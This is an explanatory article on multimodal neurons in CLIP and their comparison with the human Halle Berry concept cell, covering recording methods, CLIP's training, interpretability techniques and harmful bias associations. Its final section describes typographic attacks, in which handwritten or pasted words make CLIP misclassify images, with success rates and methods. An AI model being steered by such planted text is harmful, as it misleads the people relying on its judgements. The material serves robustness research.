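# Multimodal neurons in CLIP and the comparison with the Halle Berry neuron

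## The Halle Berry neuron and CLIP before March 2021

CLIP is a neural network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In March 2021, Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some individual units in CLIP each respond to one concept, whether it appears in photographs, drawings or images of written words. They compared the best-known of these units, which responds to Spider-Man, with a human brain cell that had responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

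### The 2005 recordings

The Halle Berry neuron was found in a study of eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the patients' brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, choosing the sites on clinical grounds alone. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby cells through fine wires at the electrode tips. The wires lay in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and usually the amygdala. Lasting memories depend on this region.

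A cell in this region may respond to almost nothing a patient sees, so the team first ran a screening session to find pictures that triggered a response. In this session, usually held early in the morning, the patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the team had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each, in shuffled order, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face. The team then identified the pictures that had triggered a response in at least one cell. In a testing session soon afterward, they showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, varying the clothes, size and angle.

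They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were multi-units, clusters of neighbouring cells whose spikes the software could not tell apart. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count was at least two and exceeded the resting level by five standard deviations. By this strict criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

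A unit that fires at one photograph of an actress could be responding to her dress or the background, so the team tested each responsive unit for invariance. If a unit had fired at a picture of a certain person, they ranked all the pictures by the number of spikes each had triggered and computed the area under the ROC curve. The area equals 1 if every picture of that person triggered more spikes than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the person made no difference. A unit passed only if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. About one or two of the 132 units would have passed by chance, but 51 did: 38 for a person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a food.

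The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively both to an individual and to that individual's name. This property, which made the Halle Berry cell famous, therefore appeared in less than one per cent of all the units recorded.

The Halle Berry neuron was in the right anterior hippocampus of one patient and was nearly silent at rest. It fired in response to photographs of Berry, a pencil drawing of her and the letter string "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a film role she had recently played, but not to pictures of other Catwomen. Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention this last control without showing the data. *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* (Quian Quiroga, 2013) later gave the full tally. The cell responded to four ordinary pictures of Berry, three of her in costume with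 her face hidden, one caricature of her and her name. It did not respond to five caricatures of other people, seven other names or 78 pictures of other people, animals and places. Photographs, a drawing and a written name share no visual feature, so the natural interpretation is that the cell responded to the person they represent.

One recording in the left anterior hippocampus responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and also to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had misidentified as the Sydney Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". The cells seem to have responded to what the patient thought the picture showed, rather than to the building actually in it. This evidence is weaker than the Halle Berry case for two reasons. The recording was a multi-unit, which combines signals from several cells, so different cells may have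 responded to different pictures. The two buildings also presumably look somewhat alike, since the patient confused them.

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reviews later experiments that gave better evidence for the same interpretation. When researchers flashed a picture so briefly that patients recognized it on some trials and missed it on others, the cells fired only when patients recognized it, although the picture and its duration were the same each time. Some cells also fired when patients imagined a picture, or recalled a film clip while nothing was on the screen.

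### Spoken names and the grandmother cell

Patients in the 2005 study saw names but did not hear them. In a press account, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) mistakenly wrote that the Halle Berry cell fired when the patient heard her name. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) tested spoken names four years later, in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. They presented each person or thing as three pictures, a written name and a name in a computer-generated voice. One cell in the left anterior hippocampus fired at all three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and at her name in both forms. Another, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, did the same for Saddam Hussein and for nothing else in the set.

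The follow-up also showed that such responses can form within a day or two. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, five of the more than 750 neurons sampled in seven patients responded to one or more of the researchers running the experiment. None of the patients had met these researchers before the study.

Cells like these revived the old idea of a grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person or thing, such as one's grandmother, and to nothing else. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted something close to it in 1967, and Jerry Lettvin gave it its popular name in 1969. Critics object that a brain built this way would run out of cells, and that the death of one cell would erase the concept it represented. The second objection applies only if each concept has a single cell, and in Lettvin's story several thousand cells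 represented "mother". The opposite extreme is a distributed code, in which each cell responds to many things and only the pattern across a large population of cells identifies what is present.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues placed their 2005 results between a fully distributed code and one in which each neuron codes for a single thing. A fully distributed code fits badly with cells that respond to very few pictures, and the presence of a particular person could in principle be inferred from very few such cells. But the team explicitly declined to claim that single neurons code uniquely for single things, for three reasons. Some units had responded to two different individuals or objects. The team had also tested only a tiny share of the things a person can recognize, so a cell that fired only for Halle Berry among a hundred pictures might have fired for something else in the next hundred.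 Finally, if each cell responded to exactly one thing, a team with half an hour and about ninety pictures would almost never find that thing. They often found a picture that made a cell respond, which suggests that each cell responds to many things.

Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that, of roughly a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, fewer than a million help represent any one concept, and that each neuron helps represent between 50 and 150 concepts. They treat both figures as upper bounds, because the patients were shown pictures of things they cared about and the most selective cells are the easiest to miss.

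When a cell responds to two things, they tend to be related. The Oprah Winfrey cell also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and other cells responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, or to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Hardly any recording could count against the grandmother cell idea if such a cell can be said to stand for something broader, such as the cast of *Friends*. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely, but his definition admits cells for whole categories such as animals or houses. Under the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's stricter definition, which Roy also quotes, a grandmother cell contributes directly to the representation of one familiar thing and no other, so the Whoopi Goldberg response is a counterexample.

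Most of the field has settled on the more neutral term "concept cell" for a human brain cell that responds to different pictures of one person or thing and to its name. The term doesn't imply that the cell responds to nothing else. Rey and colleagues connect these cells with memory more than with sight. The cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, at least 100 milliseconds later than the visual areas that send them input, and people with damage to the medial temporal lobe can generally still see and recognize pictures but struggle to remember them.

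### Artificial neurons and CLIP

An artificial neuron is a much simpler object: one unit of a neural network, which outputs a number, its activation, for each input. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an image network, the first layer of neurons takes in the colour values of the pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights *w* and constants *b* in small steps that reduce the network's errors. After training, a researcher can read the activation of every neuron on millions of images, whereas the neuroscientists could record only tens of cells for half an hour.

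CLIP consists of two such networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

The training is contrastive: the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. At each step it receives a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions and computes the similarity of every image vector with every caption vector, which fills a table of *N* × *N* numbers. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The *N* true pairs lie on the table's diagonal. For image *i*, with *s*ᵢⱼ its similarity to caption *j*, the error to reduce is

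−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a small number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The error is small when the true caption scores well above all the others. A matching term does the same for each caption over all the images. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP* (2021), gives the size of the task: for each image, pick the right text out of 32,768. OpenAI had first tried to train a network to produce the caption from the image, and found the contrastive method four to ten times more efficient.

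This error depends only on the final vectors and has no term that favours one neuron per concept, so what single neurons in the middle of the network come to respond to is a by-product. However, reducing the error moves the vectors of pictures closer together even when the pictures share little except their captions. A photograph of a spider, a cartoon of one and a sign with the word "spider" on it are all likely to come with text about spiders.

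After training, CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the probability of class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

where *s*ₖ is the cosine similarity between the picture and caption *k*. Here is an invented example, with a photograph of an apple, three captions and τ = 0.01:

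| Caption | Similarity *s* | *s*/τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of an apple. | 0.27 | 27 | 88.0% |
| A photo of a pear. | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
| A photo of a teapot. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

Small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. The probabilities always add up to one across the captions CLIP is given, so the answer depends on the list as well as the picture. OpenAI saw this effect when it gave CLIP a list of labels that included "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into such offensive classes, and about 9% after OpenAI added "child" to the list.

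Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification with a thousand categories, matching the original ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on the test's own 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP had also learned some ability to read, which OpenAI noted does not happen in ordinary ImageNet models. It got only 88% of handwritten digits right, where people get nearly all of them. But when OpenAI turned film-review sentences into images, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations) classified their sentiment as well as a basic language model that had the text itself.

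### Vision networks before CLIP

Earlier image networks learned from a fixed list of categories. More than 25,000 workers labelled the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, but to a network trained on it, each label is only a position in the list. The network never sees the word "spider" as text during training, so it is unlikely to learn to treat a picture of those letters like a picture of the animal. Earlier networks also had trouble with sketches and cartoons. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's March 2021 announcement of the finding, ranks test sets of sketches and other renderings of objects among the hardest in the field and reports that CLIP outperformed existing systems on them.

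*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man neuron with neuron 483 of Inception v1, an image classifier from Google. Neuron 483 responds to photographs of people's faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. It detects people in general, whereas the other two each respond to one individual. This single example illustrates the contrast but doesn't show how many neurons in older networks could respond to drawings.

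## The neurons found in CLIP in March 2021

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every version of CLIP they examined, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* focuses on a mid-sized version called RN50-x4. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. As Feucht and Bau explain in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a "neuron" in such a network usually means one filter, whose output is a grid of numbers, one for each place in the picture. Some researchers call the filter a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the grid.

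The team mostly studied the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 of these neurons in RN50-x4. After this layer, CLIP pools the grids and converts the result into the vector it compares with captions.

### How the team studied the neurons

The simplest method was to look at dataset examples, which are the real images that activate a neuron most. Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov first noticed the Spider-Man neuron this way. However, real images contain many things. If the top images all show a man in a red and blue costume, the neuron may be responding to the man, the costume or just the colours.

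Feature visualization starts from random noise instead. A program computes which small changes to the pixels would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats until the image activates the neuron strongly. This works badly for a neuron that responds to faces, logos and written words, because the program tends to draw all of them on top of each other or to draw only one.

Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image toward a chosen theme, such as text or faces. The team first collected images on the theme and trained a linear probe on a lower layer of CLIP to tell them from ordinary photographs. The program then looked for the image that maximized

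*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *x* is the image, *g* is the part of the network up to the lower layer, and *f* is the part from there to the neuron. *g*(*x*) is a list of intermediate activations, and *f*(*g*(*x*)) is the neuron's activation. The gradient ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) gives how much the neuron's activation would change if each intermediate activation rose slightly. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the gradient and *g*(*x*) entry by entry, which gives a rough estimate of how much each intermediate activation contributes to the neuron's response. The dot then multiplies these estimates by the probe's weights *w*, which are high for activations typical of the theme, and adds up the products.

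The second term is therefore large only when the neuron responds to the theme. A simpler objective, *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · *g*(*x*), would reward the program for drawing letters even if the neuron did not respond to them. The team found that this objective produced much worse images.

Later work gives reason to be careful with all feature visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to Inception v1 that made its visualizations show arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. That result requires deliberate tampering, but they also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from natural images, so a visualization may not show how a neuron responds to photographs. Newer methods produce clearer pictures, though these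 can still mislead. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study with 58 participants in which its visualizations were easier to understand than earlier ones. The tests that used real images and words are stronger evidence for the claims about the CLIP neurons than the visualizations are.

The team rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. Some neurons responded to words in more than one language. A "positivity" neuron, for example, fired for images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although it recognized scripts such as Arabic and Chinese and activated the neurons for the matching regions.

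All of these methods favour a neuron's strongest responses. To see the weaker ones, the team divided the range from a neuron's lowest activation to its highest into equal steps and sampled a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to make the resulting plots, which show what share of the images at a given activation level belong to a category. They don't show what share of a category's images activate the neuron, and a rare category can easily be missed among the vast number of images that barely activate it.

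### The Spider-Man neuron

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in the layer. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, to real spiders and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". It also responds to Peter Parker, the character's secret identity, and to other heroes and villains from the films and comics.

This neuron receives only image input. "Text" here means words inside an image, and CLIP's text encoder plays no part in the neuron's response. The neuron is multimodal in the sense that it responds to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. The patient in the Halle Berry recording likewise saw the actress's name on a screen. The spoken names in the 2009 follow-up have no real counterpart in CLIP's image encoder. Goh and colleagues suggested that the match between the two encoders might be a counterpart,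 but they found it less interesting because CLIP's training directly produces it.

Other neurons in the layer have a similar range:

| Neuron | Responds to pictures of | Responds to written words such as |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | the colour | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Happiness | smiles | "joy" |
| Surprise | shocked faces, even mostly hidden ones | "OMG!", "WTF" |
| Mental illness | sad or stressed faces and drugs, more weakly | "depression", "therapy", "psycho" |

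To estimate how typical such neurons are, the team checked a sample of 50 by hand. They judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, each of which the team could interpret. They could not explain the remaining 6%. The sample is small, and these were the team's own judgements. They did not assess how many of the neurons were multimodal. The only source for that is Goh's statement, reported in Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), that a majority of CLIP's neurons show evidence of being multimodal.

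The unrelated things that a polysemantic neuron in CLIP responded to often had a superficial link, unlike cars and the heads of cats, which one neuron in Inception v1 responds to. One CLIP neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look alike in writing, and to other things associated with each. The team called such neurons "conjoined". They suggested that the link might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or that it might let the network represent more concepts with the same neurons. They also allowed that it could be coincidence, because there are so many possible links between any two concepts.

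### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, when he was president, and the team guessed that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. The Trump neuron responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political messages such as "Make America Great Again" on hats.

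The team collected about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, based on the neuron's activations across the dataset. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The activations of these neurons have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, in which values that high would practically never occur.

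Below that level, the neuron also responds to other people. The team searched Google Images for various public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed pictures without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. The neuron fired for Mike Pence, Trump's vice president, and Steve Bannon, his former adviser, but more weakly than for Trump. It generally fired more strongly for people more closely associated with him. The shared pose and setting make this a better test than mixed photographs, since a response to podiums or microphones would have appeared for everyone.

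At the other end of the scale, the images with the most negative values included the rappers Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned Black or gay rights, so the team took the top ten Google Images results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" without first looking at their activations. Most of these fell between three and six standard deviations below zero. These values are measured before the network turns negative numbers into zero, so later layers receive the same zero from a picture of King as from any other picture with a negative value. The pattern shows which subjects the neuron's weights have come to score negatively, but it doesn't by itself affect CLIP's answers.

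### Region and emotion neurons

About 4% of the neurons in the layer respond to geographic regions. The team based this figure on the written words that activated each neuron most, and a looser definition would give up to 8%. The regions range in size from the whole Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. Many of these neurons respond to their region on a world map, even an unlabeled one. They also respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group.

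In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah, a co-author of the paper, said he thought region neurons form because where a photograph is set affects what people write about it. For example, a caption is more likely to mention maple syrup if the picture comes from Canada. On this view, the neuron helps with a wide range of captions and doesn't stand for the word "Canada". Olah said he would never have predicted so much geography, and he took this as a warning against looking inside a network only for what one expects to find.

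The team labelled more than 400 images for an Africa neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones, which are far more common, came mostly from the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A researcher who had looked only at the top dataset examples would have called it a neuron for flags and names.

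Dozens of other neurons respond to signs of emotion in faces, body language, animals, drawings and words. These signs may differ from what the person in the picture feels. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so most of those words must correspond to combinations of neurons.

### How neurons combine

The team first used ImageNet to study how the neurons combine. They trained a linear classifier on the neurons and forced most of its weights to zero, so that each of the thousand classes depended on only three neurons on average. The classifier's top five guesses included the right class for 56.4% of the images, which is poor by modern standards but well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. The weights were also easy to interpret. For example, a bird neuron counted as evidence for the bald eagle, the magpie and the albatross, and a string-instrument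 neuron for the violin, the cello and the banjo.

These groupings roughly match ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which OpenAI never gave to CLIP. Goh and colleagues suggested that such a hierarchy may be universal in learning systems. A simpler explanation is that caption writers talk about birds and dogs, so the hierarchy was present in CLIP's training text.

Zero-shot classification has no trained weights for each class, because the weights come from the caption. If one ignores where things are in the picture, CLIP's score for an image and a text is approximately

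score = (*x*ᵢₘ₉ᵀ *W* *x*ₜₑₓₜ) / (‖*x*ᵢₘ₉‖ ‖*x*ₜₑₓₜ‖)

where *x*ᵢₘ₉ is the list of neuron activations for the image, *x*ₜₑₓₜ is the vector for the text, *W* is a fixed table of numbers that CLIP learned in training, and the bars stand for the length of each vector. This form is called bilinear because, apart from the division by the lengths, it is linear in the image and linear in the text. For a given text, *W* *x*ₜₑₓₜ is a list with one weight per neuron. The top of the fraction is each neuron's activation times its weight, added up. The caption thus works as an instruction about which neurons to count and by how much.

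The team used this to break emotion words into neurons. They computed the weights for sentences such as "i am feeling jealous", and then looked for the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. Jealousy came out as

jealous ≈ success + grumpy

and boredom as relaxed + grumpy. The team cleaned up these sums by hand, removing neurons that responded to pairs of letters or words, and the names of the neurons are their own. They did make one direct check. For each sum they took the neuron with the largest weight, artificially raised its activation while CLIP looked at a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that the neuron really contributes to CLIP's answer, whereas most of the evidence about single neurons in the paper shows only what they respond to.

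### Harmful associations

Some of the neurons link concepts in ways that reflect prejudice. OpenAI listed a Middle East neuron (number 1895) associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Similar links appeared in the emotion sums. The sum for "confident" included a neuron for being overweight, and the sum for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture.

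Looking at a single neuron can be misleading, so the team also compared words across the whole layer. They took the activations for a picture of each word, subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words, and computed the cosine similarity between the results for different words. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, but only because any two pictures of black text on a white background activate many of the same neurons.

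*Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) later found that such associations affect what CLIP does with photographs of people. Both earlier measurements concern the inside of the network, where an association need not affect the output, but this study tested CLIP's final vectors. It collected 250 Flickr images for each of 14 groups and measured which words CLIP placed closest to them. The closest words included "terrorist" for images related to Islam and to Arabs, and "undocumented" for images related to Mexicans. For images related to Christianity, the closest were "saint" and "saintly".

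The associations probably come from the training data, though the best evidence concerns a different dataset and mostly gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of 400 million images paired with text. They found that people their software perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A linear fit to how often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on this collection, including versions of CLIP.

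In 2021, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that a relatively small number of extra training examples could break CLIP's unwanted associations. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that they would likely remain even after further training. Olah doubted that such neurons should be removed at all. CLIP has a neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and he told 80,000 Hours that this neuron might help match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. He was more concerned about the breadth of the problem, because CLIP had neurons for almost every trait that US law protects from discrimination. These included pregnancy, parenthood and disability, which researchers seldom check for bias.

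### Missing neurons and the choice of a name

Most of the people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own. Mike Pence, for example, has none, and CLIP represents him partly through the Trump neuron's weaker response to him. The people and places that have their own neurons also vary between CLIP models. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a neuron for Europe.

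Researchers at OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often identify San Francisco in their own photographs, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must be somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction (a particular weighted combination of many neurons) or in some more complicated form.

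CLIP can identify where photographs were taken, and several later systems build on this ability. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) found that, after further training on this task, CLIP depended more on the layout of a scene, while vegetation and sky remained important. Many places share such cues, so CLIP may well recognize a city from a mixture of them without having a neuron for that city.

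Goh and colleagues rejected the term "grandmother neuron" because the neurons they found also respond to associated things, and they worried that "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into them. Olah also said he felt nervous about describing them as concepts. The team preferred to think of each one as a visual version of a "topic feature", a term from the study of language models for something that activates across words on the same subject. The Trump neuron's response to Mike Pence would be a mistake if the neuron stood for the concept of Donald Trump, but it would be expected if the neuron tracked a topic.

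## Typographic attacks from 2021 to 2026

When researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack, in which someone adds written words to a scene or image and the model classifies it according to those words. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He suggested the attacks after the team found that CLIP used text to classify pictures, and Chelsea Voss tested them.

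### The 2021 tests

To measure how often the attack works, the team automated it. A program wrote a chosen text on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, using the same font and the same eight positions each time. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack succeeded if the target class became CLIP's top answer, and images CLIP had already put in that class did not count. For one photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photograph eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

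The team found the words in two ways. They looked through the neurons for ones that responded to particular text, and they searched the names of ImageNet's classes for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves. These are some of the results for linear probes trained on CLIP's activations:

| Added text | Target class | How the team found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
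| "trash" | waste container | neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best of these rates are similar to those of adversarial patches, which are computer-designed stickers meant to make a network classify an image as, for example, a toaster. The comparison is loose because the patches were tested on a different model. Typographic attacks need only a pen and not the computation used to design a patch, and the team remarked that a six-year-old could carry one out.

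Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, found that CLIP classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a bee, because "bee" was among the available classes and "beetle" was not. Writing a small "bike" on a picture of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The paper also described CLIP as tending to "read first, look later". Some later papers credit a version of this phrase to Goh and colleagues, who did not use it.

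### Whether multimodal neurons cause the errors

Goh and colleagues wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. A word can mislead a model only if the model can read, but a model could read without single neurons that respond to both a word and the thing it names. The attacks found by searching class names show only that CLIP can read, because that search did not involve the neurons.

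The piggy bank attack is better evidence. Neuron 1330, which OpenAI called the finance neuron, responds to pictures of piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. The team used this overlap to predict an error they could not have predicted from the words "piggy bank". However, the prediction would also have come true if the link between dollar signs and money were spread over many neurons and neuron 1330 were only the easiest to notice.

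OpenAI wrote that forcing the finance neuron to fire could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. But the researchers made it fire by covering the picture in dollar signs, which presumably changed the activations of many other neurons too. They didn't report a direct test, which would be to hold the finance neuron (neuron 1330) at its normal level while the dollar signs were in the picture and check whether CLIP recognized the dog again. A linear probe uses only CLIP's activations, so the added text must have changed some of them, but the success rates aren't enough to tell which changes mattered.

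The team also compared the errors with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word if the word names a different colour. They gave CLIP pictures of such words and had it choose the colour by zero-shot classification, and its error rate was very high. People can compensate for the conflict by taking longer, whereas CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture.

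Another reason not to take the comparison far is that a high error rate alone doesn't show whether a written word affects a network the way it affects people. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) points out that when people name a picture with a word written over it, the interference depends on how the meanings of the picture and word are related. A network might instead let any legible word override the picture, regardless of how the two are related.

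Stanislav Fort replied within days with *Pixels still beat text*. Fort pasted handwritten class names onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes. Adding the correct names raised CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures from 87.37% to 100%. Fort then computed tiny changes to the pixels that pushed each picture toward another class. These changes easily overrode the labels, even when the label and the picture agreed. For example, CLIP classified a dog with a "bird" label as a bird, and then as a frog after the pixel changes.

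The pixel changes were less effective when Fort confined them to the label. They often failed to change the model's answer, perhaps because the label covered so little of the picture. Small pixel changes also fool image classifiers that cannot read, so this weakness does not come from multimodal neurons. Fort needed access to the model's internals to compute the changes, while someone writing a word on a sticky note needs no such access.

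### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP's training rewards reading text in images. If a picture of a book cover is captioned with the book's title, the model can match the two by reading the title, without recognizing anything else in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common such pairs are in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. They ran text-recognition software on all the images and found text in 54.6% of them, and about 61% of those had a caption that repeated at least one of the words exactly.

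The researchers then erased the text from images and used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to measure how well the images still matched their captions. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they erased areas matching the shape and position of text in other, randomly chosen images. This lowered the average only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the text rather than from damage to the picture. The team also trained new CLIP models on different parts of the collection. Models trained on captions that repeated the text became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the count of captions, because the team controlled the training data.

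OpenAI trained its CLIP models on a different collection, so the figures for LAION-2B are only a guide to those models' training data. The two collections are connected, though, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. CLIP matches words written in an image with the caption, so this filter will tend to keep pairs whose captions repeat those words.

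A later benchmark supports the idea that this kind of filtering passes the weakness on. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested models on photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They compared models with the same design trained on differently filtered versions of one pool of web data. The model trained on the unfiltered pool chose the right object 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the one trained on pairs selected with OpenAI's CLIP. With the words covered, both scored about 98%.

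A model's tendency to match words with words doesn't fully predict how often a label will make it misidentify an object. Lin and colleagues showed two models words on a plain background and found that one trained on LAION-2B favoured text more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP. But OpenAI's models made more mistakes on the sticky-note photographs. One medium-sized design was 62.5% accurate when trained on LAION-2B and 40.1% accurate when trained by OpenAI.

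### How text reaches the answer in vision transformers

Research on where the errors arise inside CLIP has focused on vision transformers, image networks that split a picture into patches and pass information between them through a process called attention. In CLIP, an extra position called the class token collects a summary of the whole image. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions.

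Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote the name of a wrong class on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other the written word. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every model tested. Information about the object therefore reaches the class token earlier than information about the word, so "read first, look later" describes these models poorly.

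The probes also showed that the attention layers were adding the information. To find the heads responsible, the team put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

*T* = Σₓ (attention to patches with text in *x* / attention to all patches in *x*)

Here *x* is an image, and "attention" means how much the class token draws from a patch through that head. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few in the second half of the network had very high scores. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also drew more from the patches of some ordinary ImageNet pictures, and these pictures contained watermarks or copyright notices.

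A head can attend to text without affecting the answer, so the team next tested the effect of switching heads off. They worked down the list from the highest score, blocking each head's output to the class token. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. At most about a tenth of any model's heads stayed off.

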